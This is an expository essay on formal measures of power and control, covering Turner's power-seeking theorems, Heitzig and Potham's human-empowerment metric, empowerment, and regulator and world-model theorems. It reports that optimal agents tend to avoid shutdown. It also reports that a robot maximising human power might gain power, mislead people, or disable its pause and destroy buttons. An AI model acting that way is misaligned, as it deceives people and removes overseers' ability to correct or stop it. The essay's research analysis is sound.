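### What most goals have in common

Turner and colleagues' best-known result concerns which actions are optimal for most reward functions. Suppose one action leads to a set of options, and another leads to a larger set that contains a copy of the first, with different states in the same arrangement. Whenever a reward function makes the first action strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the second action strictly better. So among all the ways of reassigning a given set of rewards to states, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller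 one. For agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, this means that optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of lasting outcomes, and so to avoid a state such as being shut down, from which nothing else is reachable. Because the theorem counts every reassignment equally, it doesn't show that a particular goal favours the larger set, or that the goals people give to machines do. It covers optimal policies in finite environments where the agent sees the full state, and learned policies are rarely optimal.

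Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement that the agent act optimally. Their example is the video game Pac-Man with three final outcomes: immediate death, eating a cherry and eating an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and staying alive is best in four. Their theorem requires only that the choice be "retargetable", meaning that for each setting that leads to death there are, for example, two others that lead to survival. An agent that always makes the same move fails this condition. So does a learning algorithm too weak to find its way out of the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, because it stays there whatever the rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable, and they state that their results don't prove that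 anyone will build a machine that seeks power over the world.

Drawing a warning from the theorem raises a separate problem. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that power, in the sense of being able to achieve a range of goals, is compatible with any number of aims, including a selfless wish to benefit humanity. An agent can keep its options open without taking options away from anyone. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that results of this kind give only limited support to a general claim about power-seeking if they rest on substantial assumptions about goals or environments. According to that paper, the results are more likely to predict behaviour where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

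### Which goals count?

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions, so a state that leaves the agent no further options can still have the highest POWER. This happens if every reward function in the distribution gives 1 to a particular dead end and 0 to every other state.

Turner and colleagues reply by considering every reassignment of the rewards, as in their theorem about optimal actions. If one state's options contain a copy of another's, the first state has more POWER than the second under at least as many reassignments as it has less. The claim that more options give more POWER is therefore meaningful without choosing a single distribution. However, the result compares only two states at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that most distributions rank three states in the expected order. It also doesn't apply when neither state's options contain a copy of the other's, which is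 probably the usual case in a realistic environment.

When every state gets an independent reward, POWER depends on how someone has divided the world into states. For example, if each possible ending gets its own random reward, POWER is 0.98 for Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' board of useless switches, which has 64 endings, and 0.83 for the useful interface, which has five. Like empowerment, POWER wrongly ranks the useless switches higher. Both measures also give an agent credit for an unplugged lamp if the state includes a record of the agent's own actions.

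The scrambled lamp's POWER also depends on which goals are counted. It is 1/2 if the goals concern only the light. If each combination of lamp and coin has its own reward, POWER rises to 0.62, because the agent can then choose between "lit on heads, dark on tails" and the reverse.

The advantage of POWER is that it can include a judgement about which differences matter. If only the four things the person might want are rewarded, the interface scores much higher than the board. But someone has to make that judgement, and people who make it differently will measure different amounts of power.

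### Detours

Turner and colleagues use a counterexample to show that optimal agents do not necessarily seek POWER. It works like a row of three rooms, A, B and C, with no way back. The agent starts outside and can enter either A or B. From A it can stay or go on to B, and from B it can stay or go on to C.

With γ close to 1, room A has a POWER of 3/4, because three lasting options remain, and B has a POWER of 2/3. An agent therefore seeks more POWER by entering A than by going straight to B. But entering A is optimal only when A itself has the highest reward, which is true for one third of reward functions. For the other two thirds, going straight to B gets the agent to its goal a step sooner.

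According to Turner and colleagues, the difference arises because POWER depends on the mean of optimal value across goals, whereas the share of goals for which an action is optimal is more like a median. Entering A greatly increases the achievable value for a few goals and slightly reduces it for many. This doesn't seem to be a serious objection to POWER as a measure, since a person who would have more power in one place can still have good reason to go elsewhere if they know what they want. The difference does matter for predicting behaviour, which is why the theorem about average reward concerns where agents end up rather than every step they take on the way.

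### Power to win the lottery

A harder objection is that the measure assumes optimal play. Some policy picks next week's winning lottery ticket, so everyone counts as having the power to win. Turner and colleagues accept that this is wrong and offer a second definition for agents that don't know the best policy.

The definition of "suboptimal POWER" adds a function, pol, that takes a reward function and returns the best policy the agent knows for it. Suboptimal POWER is the average reward the agent would get by following those policies. It equals ordinary POWER if pol always returns an optimal policy.

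Their example has a left branch and a right branch. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right there are three final states, but two of them each require one particular action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰, and all the other actions lead to the third. An agent that explores at random will soon find every final state except the two hidden ones. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1 and a very patient agent, the values are:

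| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | Left branch | Right branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two hidden actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent has more power on the left if it doesn't know the hidden actions, and more on the right if it does. Learning counts as gaining power even though the environment stays the same.

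The definition also helps when information is hidden from the agent. If someone tosses the scrambled lamp's coin once and covers it, a fully informed policy could put the lamp in whichever state the goal favors, for a POWER of 2/3. An agent that can't see the coin has a POWER of 1/2 in the first round. Kalman's controllability doesn't make this distinction for the cart with only a speedometer. But calculating suboptimal POWER requires knowing exactly what the agent would do for each goal, and Turner and colleagues don't say how to find this out.

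### Power that depends on other agents

A person's power also depends on what other people do. For example, a lamp might be lit if either a manager or an employee has switched it on. If the employee always leaves their switch off, the manager can choose whether the lamp is lit, and has a POWER of 2/3. The manager's POWER falls to 0.58 if the employee switches it on at random half the time, and to 1/2 if the employee's switch is always on.

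Stavrianos, working with Turner, set out to extend POWER to settings with several agents, partly to formalize the idea that agents with different goals will tend to fight over resources. Each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies, so expressing one agent's POWER as a single number requires some assumption about the other agents.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, put that assumption into the definition. They want a measure of human power that an AI system (the "robot") could try to increase without knowing or guessing what any person actually wants. The robot needs a model of how the world works, a list of goals each person might have, and a model of how people would behave if they had each goal. The model of behavior can include mistakes, habits and social norms.

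A goal here is a set of states in which the person counts as having got what they want. A person's capability C for a goal follows three rules:

- If the goal already holds, C is 1.
- If the episode has ended without it, C is 0.
- Otherwise, C is γ times the expected value of C at the next step.

C is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. A goal that the person is certain to reach in two steps has a C of 0.81 when γ is 0.9. The expectation uses the robot's policy, the person's likely behaviour given the goal, and the other people's behaviour averaged over the goals they might have.

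The person's individual power is then

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum covers all the possible goals and ζ is a number greater than 1. A person who can reliably attain k goals and no others has log₂ k bits. With ζ = 2, capabilities of (1, 1, 0) for three goals give log₂ 2, or 1 bit, and capabilities of (1, ½, ½) give log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. The capabilities add up to 2 in both cases, but squaring them favours the goals the person can count on.

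### Why this formula?

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for I from seven conditions. Four of them are fairly mild: the labels of the goals don't matter, more capability always means more power, a goal the agent is equally able to achieve in two situations doesn't affect which situation gives it more power, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Together these imply that I is an increasing function of a sum with one term for each goal, and the other three conditions determine the rest of the formula.

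- *Reliability.* Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Each term must therefore grow faster and faster as C rises.
- *Delay.* Multiplying every capability by the same factor never changes which of two situations gives more power. Each term must then be a power of C, with an exponent above 1.
- *Additivity.* If a person faces two unrelated situations, their power in both together is the sum of their power in each. This brings in the logarithm. Two desk lamps allow four combined goals, and log₂ 4 is 1 + 1.

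The additivity step is flawed because it multiplies the separate capabilities to get the capability for a combined goal, which doesn't account for Heitzig and Potham's discounting of delay. If each lamp takes one step to set and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the capability for each lamp is 0.9. Both lamps can be set in the same step, so the capability for the combined goal is also 0.9, rather than the product, 0.81. The result holds without discounting and approximately when γ is close to 1.

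The reliability condition is the most debatable of the seven. With ζ = 2, a room with two certain destinations gives 1 bit, while a room with four destinations, each reachable half the time, gives 0. Yet many participants in Modirshanechi and colleagues' experiment preferred more possible destinations to fewer certain ones. The condition is therefore not a matter of common sense, though it could still be right, since people may misjudge their own power.

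One reason Heitzig and Potham give for choosing ζ = 2 is that it makes the values for full control and pure chance equal and opposite. Suppose k outcomes are possible and each is a goal. Full control gives log₂ k bits, and an outcome that is fixed in advance gives 0. If chance picks the outcome regardless of what the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k. With ζ = 2, this is −log₂ k, which they interpret as "nature" having all the power.

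For the lamps over a single round, ignoring delay, the three measures compare as follows.

| Lamp | Empowerment | POWER | I, with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Desk lamp with loose wire | 0.53 bits | 0.63 | 0.70 bits |
| Street lamp | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Coin lamp | 0 bits | 0.50 | −1 bit |
| Scrambled lamp, coin hidden | 0 bits | 0.50 | −1 bit |
| Scrambled lamp, coin seen first | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |

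The street lamp and the coin lamp get different scores even though the agent has no influence over either. The difference makes sense for Heitzig and Potham's purpose, since a robot that maximises I has a reason to remove uncertainty from people's lives. But the formula is not a plain measure of what a person can bring about, because the score depends on predictability as well as influence.

### How it relates to empowerment

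Heitzig and Potham prove that I with ζ = 1 is at least as large as empowerment when a perfectly rational person makes a single choice and has one goal for each outcome. For the lamp with the loose wire, I is 0.85 bits and empowerment is 0.53 bits. For larger ζ, I is at least as large as a version of empowerment that subtracts a penalty for outcomes the person can't predict from their action.

The inequality fails once people make mistakes, because I, unlike empowerment, accounts for them. Suppose a robot can offer someone any number of options, and the person is ten times as likely to pick the one they want as any other given option. With ζ = 2, I is 0.72 bits for two options and 1.47 for nine. For a hundred it falls to −0.25, because the person then picks the right one only 9% of the time. Nine options maximize I, whereas empowerment keeps rising with the number of options, reaching 6.64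 bits for a hundred.

A person's power also depends on what they know about the robot. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a robot that can do either of two tasks and a person with two buttons. If the robot simply does one task, the person has 0 bits of power. If each button triggers a different task but the buttons are unlabelled, the person must guess and has −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a rational person has 1 bit. As with the scrambled lamp, a person with unlabelled buttons can't tell what each action will do, here because the robot's plan is hidden rather than the coin.

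Counting goals can still give too much weight to trivial differences. If the list of goals splits "have coffee" into ten brands and leaves "see a doctor" as one item, control over coffee counts for more. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and suggest treating every possible state as a goal, so that nobody has to write the list. That removes one source of bias, but control over the board of useless switches again counts as great power, because every combination of switch positions is a separate state.

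### Adding up power over people

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

with one term for each person. A person with little power contributes a large term, which pulls P down, and a person with enormous power contributes almost nothing. The number ξ sets how much inequality matters.

With ξ = 1, P is 1 bit for two people with 2 bits each, but 0.68 bits if one has 1 bit and the other has 3. Under this formula, the loss of one person's last choice between two things can also outweigh any gain to others. If two people have 1 bit each, P is 0, and if one of them drops to 0 bits, P becomes negative however much the other gains. With ξ = 2, the same loss outweighs any gain to three other people who started with 1 bit each, and with ξ = 3, any gain to seven.

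Heitzig and Potham admit that this may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. P also has the less welcome property of falling whenever the population grows, unless the newcomer has unlimited power. Three people with 1 bit each have a P of −0.58, although none is worse off than when there were two. Heitzig and Potham expect the familiar problems of population ethics to arise in very large settings.

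A further formula combines P over time and over uncertain futures, favouring power that is steady and certain. The robot is then more likely to choose actions that score well than actions that score badly, but it does not always choose the best one. This is a precaution, because the formula almost certainly misses something important about power, and a robot that fully maximised it might sacrifice whatever it leaves out.

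### What a robot that maximised human power would do

Some of the predicted behaviour is attractive. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, their capability is 0.89 when the robot obeys at once, 0.964 when it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 when it asks for two, so the robot would ask once. (The 2025 paper arrived at two confirmations, because its formula left out the delay in the first round of asking.)

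Heitzig and Potham also list several side effects that people may not want.

- *The robot may gain power itself.* In an example from the 2025 paper, it opens boxes of switches, most of which have labels that only the robot can read. It hands over the readable ones and goes on to the next box, because sorting out the rest would take time and give the person nothing. It ends up controlling more of the world than the person does.
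- *It may mislead people about each other.* Suppose two people can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability 3/4. If only one defects, the defector succeeds for certain and the other has a chance of 1/3. If both defect, each has a chance of 1/6. Someone who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, so a robot that convinces both of them that the other will defect gets both to cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, P is −1.8 bits, compared with −3.3 if their beliefs are correct and one of them defects.
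- *It may resist being switched off.* The robot usually leaves a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, since that would end its help for good. It may disable the pause button too if people rely on it heavily. When a person has 100 bits of power with its help and 90 without, it keeps the pause button only if the chance of their pressing it at each step is below about 1 in 11.
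- *It may move power around,* from one person to another or from one time to another.

Heitzig and Potham doubt that these are faults, because each happens only when it increases total human power by their measure. This argument is more convincing for the boxes than for the deception. Two people who act on false beliefs may get what they want more often, but they don't understand the situation they are choosing in, and many people would call that a loss of power. False beliefs change the measure only through their effect on success. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and what is true.

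### The key and the door

The 2025 paper tested an earlier version of the measure in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated person. The person wanted to reach a green square but couldn't open the locked door in the way. The robot had no information about the green square and treated every open cell as a possible goal.

In training, a learning program first worked out how the person would try to reach each cell. The robot then learned its policy from a reward based on the person's power, with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1. In all five runs, each with a different random seed, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

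Moving aside is the most interesting part, since a robot rewarded only for opening doors would have no reason to do it. But the experiment used one map and one person, whose behaviour was set to match the robot's model, so it didn't test the formula for several people or any of the listed side effects. Heitzig and Potham also didn't compare their measure with ordinary empowerment, which would probably have led the robot to open the door too, since that lets the person reach more cells. They plan a companion paper with methods for larger environments and experiments to test the approach.

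## Predictive control: how much an agent must foresee in order to steer

An agent that can't tell what its actions will do has little use for the outcomes within its reach. Predictive control measures how reliably an agent can foresee the different results of its different actions. (Engineers use the similar name "model predictive control" for an algorithm that repeatedly plans a few steps ahead, which is a method of control and not a measure of it.)

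### Variety and reliability

The mutual information between an agent's actions A and the outcomes O is a difference between two quantities:

I(A;O) = H(O) − H(O|A)

H(O) is the variety of outcomes across all the actions the agent takes. H(O|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the agent has picked an action, so a low value means each action has a reliable result. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd use the difference, H(O) − H(O|A), as the degree of control for a given starting state. They call H(O|A) the control loss, by analogy with the information lost in a noisy communication channel.

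The table applies the split to a single round with each lamp, for an agent that uses both switch positions equally often.

| Lamp | Variety, H(O) | Uncertainty left, H(O\|A) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Desk lamp with loose wire | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Street lamp | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Coin lamp | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Scrambled lamp, coin hidden | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
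| Scrambled lamp, coin seen afterwards | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An agent with the timetable can forecast the street lamp perfectly, but the lamp lacks variety because only one outcome is possible at any given hour. The coin lamp's outcome can vary, but the agent can't forecast it reliably.

The last row shows why it helps to report both terms. If the agent sees the coin afterwards, the scrambled lamp gives the same 1 bit as the desk lamp, even though the agent can't foresee whether the lamp will be lit. Subtracting H(O|A) a second time would separate the two cases, leaving 1 bit for the desk lamp and 0 for the scrambled one. But the coin lamp would then score −1 bit, the same drawback as in Heitzig and Potham's formula.

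### What an agent can do and what it believes it can do

These figures use the true probability of each outcome, which the agent may not know. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, calculated from the true probabilities, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has, calculated from its beliefs about those probabilities.

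An agent's subjective empowerment can be larger or smaller than its objective empowerment. Someone who thinks a working desk lamp is unplugged has 1 bit of objective empowerment over it and 0 bits of subjective empowerment. An agent that always flips a switch at dusk and dawn might come to believe that the switch works the street lamp, which would give it 1 bit of subjective empowerment over the street lamp and 0 bits of objective empowerment.

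The two values can also agree when the agent's beliefs are wrong. Suppose an agent believes that "up" lights the desk lamp, but the wiring is reversed, so the lamp goes dark whenever the agent tries to light it. Both values are still 1 bit, because mutual information depends only on how distinct the outcomes are. Comparing the two values is therefore a weak test of whether an agent understands its controls. It would be better to compare the expected result of each action with the actual one.

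Wilson and colleagues would like to measure "true empowerment", meaning what the agent can actually do. A definition would have to allow for mistaken beliefs and for preferences that narrow the agent's choices. In an example they take from the empowerment researcher Daniel Polani, a footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball in many directions but will only shoot. (This seems a poor reason to call the footballer less powerful, since they could still pass if they wanted to.) Wilson and colleagues have no working definition of true empowerment, so their experiment uses the subjective version and ignores the limits that preferences impose.

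The experiment tests whether exploration raises empowerment. It uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents act to get the observations they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. A simulated agent in a T-shaped maze can go left, go right or visit a cue. One side has cheese and the other gives an electric shock. Each side is equally likely to have the cheese, and the cue shows which one does. Both sides are traps. Once the agent enters one, it sees the same thing for the rest of the trial whatever it does. Although the agent plans only one step ahead, it visits the cue first because the cue reduces its uncertainty.

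Wilson and colleagues calculated the empowerment in each situation. The other two columns split their figures into variety and reliability.

| Situation | Variety | Uncertainty left | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| After visiting the cue | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| In a trap | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

At the start, going left and going right are equally likely to bring cheese, so they count as one option and the cue counts as another. After the cue, all three actions have different and certain results. The gain comes entirely from reliability, since the variety of outcomes falls.

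The demonstration is narrow because Wilson and colleagues fixed the agent's beliefs to the true probabilities, so its subjective and objective empowerment never differed. The result also depends on what counts as an observation. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also senses its position, so left and right always look different and empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent explores. Wilson and colleagues note this and suggest counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about.

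They propose that exploration and empowerment are linked in general. When an agent's beliefs are correct, the ordering of context-free, contextual and state-dependent empowerment supports this proposal, because learning about the state can't lower average empowerment unless exploring changes the situation. But exploration can lower subjective empowerment if the agent's beliefs are wrong. For example, if the agent with the dusk habit tries its switch at noon, it finds that the street lamp doesn't respond, and its subjective empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.

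### How much information steering takes

W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), formulated the law of requisite variety in the 1950s. Under this law, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it has to cancel.

Take a circular dial with four positions, numbered 0 to 3. A disturbance turns the dial to a random position, and an agent that can see it tries to bring it back to 0. If the agent can turn the dial by any number of places, it always succeeds. If it can only leave the dial alone or turn it by two places, it can move 2 to 0 and 3 to 1, but the dial still ends up at either 0 or 1. With four disturbances and two responses, at least two outcomes remain. In bits,

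H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

which gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit for the dial. The law assumes that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Anyone who knows the response can then work out the disturbance from the outcome, so the outcome must carry whatever information about the disturbance the response doesn't. A reset button that sends the dial to 0 from every position breaks this assumption, and one response is then enough.

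An agent may have every response available and still not know which one to use. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit for this case:

entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy removed blind + I(X;C)

X is the state of the system before the agent acts, and C is the agent's choice of action. I(X;C) is how much information the agent's choice carries about the state. "Blind" means acting without observing the state.

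Suppose the agent can turn the dial by any number of places but observes only whether it is in the lower half (0 or 1) or the upper half (2 or 3), which is one bit of information. The four positions are equally likely, so the dial has 2 bits of entropy. Turning it blind removes no entropy, because every turn only exchanges positions. The most entropy the agent can remove is therefore 0 bits from blind turning plus 1 bit from the observation, or 1 bit. It reaches this limit by turning the dial two places whenever it is in the upper half, which leaves the dial at 0 or 1 with equal probability.

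Touchette and Lloyd's example is a two-state system that a controller can flip or leave alone, which has the same structure as the scrambled lamp. If the agent can't see the coin, it can't reduce the lamp's entropy at all. A report on the coin that is right nine times in ten gives the agent 0.53 bits of information. By acting on it, the agent can cut the lamp's entropy from 1 bit to 0.47, the lowest value possible under the limit.

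The blind term has to be the most entropy that any action could remove from any starting distribution, or the limit can fail. Suppose the dial has only two buttons. The "low" button sends 0 and 1 to 0 and leaves 2 and 3 unchanged. The "high" button sends 2 and 3 to 0, and moves 0 to 2 and 1 to 3. When all four positions are equally likely, either button removes 0.5 bits. But an agent that sees which half the dial is in can always bring it to 0 by pressing the matching button. This removes 2 bits, which is more than the 0.5 bits a button removes blindly plus the 1 bit the agent observes. The correct blind term is 1 bit, because the low button removes 1 bit when the dial starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability.

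In an unstable system the blind term can be negative. In the earlier example x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), uncertainty about x doubles at each step, which adds one bit, so the agent needs at least one bit of information per step to keep it from growing. One bit is enough if x starts between −1 and 1. The agent observes only whether x is positive and applies u = −1 if it is and u = 1 if it isn't, which keeps x in that range indefinitely. Touchette and Lloyd use the same reasoning for chaotic systems, where small differences grow at every step.

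Removing entropy is only part of control. A dial that always ends up at 3 has no entropy, but an agent that wanted it at 0 has still failed. Touchette and Lloyd therefore describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control.

### The good regulator theorem

An agent can have information about the present state without being able to predict anything. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that successful regulation also requires a model. In their setting, events S occur in a system with fixed probabilities, a regulator responds to each event with R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. An optimal regulator minimizes the entropy of Z.

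1. Suppose a regulator sometimes answers the same event with responses that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever of those outcomes is already more common would lower the entropy of Z, so the regulator isn't optimal. All the responses that an optimal regulator uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome.
2. An optimal regulator can then drop all but one of its responses to each event without changing the result.

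The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed response to each event. Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system because the regulator's behaviour is a function of the system's.

For the dial, the function might be "turn it back by as many places as it has moved", which reflects how the dial works. But if the dial has a reset button, pressing it every time works just as well. This policy also has one fixed response to each event, so it counts as a model, although it contains no information about the dial's position. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection, arguing that the theorem shows only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, which is not meaningful evidence of a model.

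Conant and Ashby themselves remarked that one might seem able to prove almost any claim like theirs by adjusting the definitions, and they accepted that a needlessly complicated regulator could be optimal without being a model. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports later complaints that the theorem defines "model" and "goodness" too loosely and that its proof doesn't clearly establish the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition of "model" is so permissive that it covers systems that don't use an internal model.

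*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the theorem to outcomes that are partly random. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses a richer notion of a model, in which an observer interprets the regulator's internal states as beliefs that the regulator updates. It proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator in this way. However, the model is part of the observer's interpretation and may be trivial, which is how the paper accounts for systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

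Conant and Ashby also discussed a more direct advantage of foresight. A cow that responded only to its blood temperature couldn't start generating heat until its blood had cooled. But a cow's skin senses cold air first, so the animal can start warming itself before then. Conant and Ashby argued that a regulator that reacts only to errors can't remove all variation, whereas one that senses the cause of a disturbance can in principle do so.

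### The internal model principle

A regulator that measures only errors can cancel some disturbances completely once it has settled. According to the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s, it can do this only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

For example, suppose the street lamp's timer has a 24-hour cycle, with the lamp lit for 12 hours and dark for 12. An agent sets its desk lamp once an hour and wants it to match the street lamp, but it sees only whether the two lamps match. Once they match every hour, the agent's observations never change, so they can't help it decide when to move the switch. It needs an internal clock with at least 24 states that advance in step with the timer.

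A more general version of the principle applies to systems that needn't be linear. It has four main conditions:

- The environment changes deterministically, and nothing the agent does affects it.
- Regulation is perfect for every state of the environment, once the agent has settled down.
- While regulation is perfect, the agent's next internal state depends only on its present one.
- For any two different states of the environment, the agent's internal states differ now or at some later time.

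The agent then has a different internal state for each environment state, and its states change in step with the environment's. Without the last condition, the agent's states still follow the environment's, but several environment states may correspond to one agent state.

The simple controller that Kennaway simulated fits this principle. It cancels a constant disturbance completely, because its output stays constant when the error is zero. If the disturbance grows by 1 unit per second and k is 100, an error of 0.01 remains. Removing that error requires a controller whose output can keep changing at a steady rate while the error is zero.

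Calling the simple controller a model of constant disturbances stretches the meaning of "model", and Thobani's objection applies to this principle too. The principle's requirement of perfect control is probably a greater limitation in practice. For example, an agent without a clock could set its desk lamp to match the street lamp's previous state, which it can work out from its own last setting and whether the lamps matched. It would be wrong for only two hours a day, one at dusk and one at dawn.

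### What an agent with many goals must know

Kennaway's controller has one task and can do it well without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must know if it can achieve many different goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and that every state is reachable from every other. They also assume that the agent sees the full state, has at least two actions and never acts at random.

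The agent must also be competent. A goal is a series of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then starting the dishwasher, or a choice between several such series. For every goal with a depth of up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can find out what the agent would do for each goal can then estimate the environment's transition probabilities. If p is the true probability of a transition, the error is at most

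√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof relies on which alternative the agent pursues in each of a series of either-or goals. For example, the desk lamp with the loose wire lights nine times in ten when the switch is up. The agent must set the switch up ten times, and its first move commits it to one of two alternatives. It succeeds under the first if the lamp lights at most r times, and under the second if the lamp lights more than r times.

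| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | more than 7 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | more than 8 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most 9 |

An optimal agent changes its choice at r = 9, so an observer can estimate that the lamp lights nine times in ten. More trials make the estimate more precise. A suboptimal agent may change its choice at a slightly different point, which makes the estimate less accurate.

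With a goal depth of 101 and p = 0.9, the error is at most 0.04 for a perfect agent and 0.13 for one with a failure rate of 0.9. So even an agent that often fails at long tasks must have learned a fairly accurate model. Rare events are an exception. If p is 0.001, the limit on even a perfect agent's error is 0.0045, more than four times p.

Agents that care only about the next state are another exception. To light the lamp on the next round, an agent needs to know that "up" is the better position, but not whether it works 60% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that no useful bounds on any transition probability can be derived from such an agent's policy.

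The paper also tests a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle longer goals, and the models recovered from their choices were more accurate. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, even though every agent violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. This suggests that the result doesn't require competence at every goal, at least in small environments.

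The theorem shows that an agent's policy encodes a model but, as Richens and colleagues point out, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The either-or goals also closely resemble bets. An agent that chose well between "the coin lamp lights at most r times" and "more than r times" would reveal the coin's bias, even though it can't influence the coin. The theorem is therefore evidence about what a competent agent can predict, including things it has no power over.

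*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize their actions, provided the failure rate is below one half. An agent that chooses between the two alternatives by coin toss always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so if a higher failure rate were allowed, its choices might reveal nothing.

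Cifuentes also covers agents that can't see the full state. Even if every state looks the same, a competent agent's choices still reveal the transition probabilities. This is possible because the goals concern the real states, and the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random after its first choice. It can achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes, and might fail if the agent also has to be quick.

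### The energy cost of foresight

Predicting the results of one's own actions requires remembering those actions, which can take energy. *The Work Capacity of Channels with Memory* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that exchanges symbols with its environment and tries to extract energy from the exchange. A machine can turn heat from its surroundings into work while randomising a memory that starts in a known state. The most work it can gain per bit equals Landauer's minimum for the work needed to erase a bit.

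The most energy an agent can extract per round, measured in bits, is the long-run average of

H(A|M) − H(O|M)

where M is the agent's memory just before it receives the observation O. The formula treats actions and observations in the same way, with opposite signs. The agent gains energy if its observations are predictable and its actions are unpredictable from its own memory. The work capacity of an environment is the highest average that any agent can achieve there.

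If actions don't affect observations, an agent reaches the work capacity exactly when it predicts as well as possible, acts at random and forgets what it did. When actions do affect observations, these aims can conflict. Fiderer and colleagues' example is equivalent to the failing bulb from the first section, which lights only half the time when the switch is up. To predict the bulb as well as possible, the agent must remember where it set the switch, so H(A|M) is zero and it can't gain any energy. An agent that uses both positions equally and forgets its choice gains 0.19 bits per round. The best agent also forgets its choice, but sets the switch up about 29% of the time and gains 0.27 bits per round.

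These are theoretical limits on energy, and they don't show that agents that predict well have less control. Ranking environments by work capacity can even give the opposite order to ranking them by empowerment.

| Lamp | Empowerment | Work capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Failing bulb | 0.32 bits | 0.27 bits |
| Street lamp | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Coin lamp | 0 bits | 0 bits |

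The agent's observations of the desk lamp match its actions, so any randomness in its actions makes those observations equally uncertain. Its observations of the street lamp are predictable however randomly it acts, so it can extract the most energy from the street lamp, even though it has no power over that lamp.

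## Is agency a degree of predictive power?

Prediction and control are closely linked, so agency is sometimes equated with predictive power, which can mean two different things. On the foresight view, a system is more of an agent the better it predicts its surroundings, and so steers them. On the predictability view, a system is more of an agent the better people can predict it by supposing that it has goals. A bacterium that swims towards sugar does well on predictability, because supposing that it wants sugar is a good guide to where it will go, but it does badly on foresight, because it forecasts almost nothing. A computer that forecasts the weather does well on foresight and badly on predictability.

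### The case for foresight

The foresight view starts from a common account of agents, found in *managed vs unmanaged agency*, as systems that model possible futures and select actions by their predicted consequences. If that is right, an agent that predicts badly will choose badly, whatever its goals or physical strength. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent competent at enough long goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. So among agents with the same body and tools, the better predictor should usually be able to achieve more.

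But that theorem shows only that competence implies predictive ability, and the foresight view also needs the converse. The theorem also covers only agents with many goals. These gaps leave the foresight view open to five problem cases, and measuring predictive control instead of accuracy alone helps with some of them.

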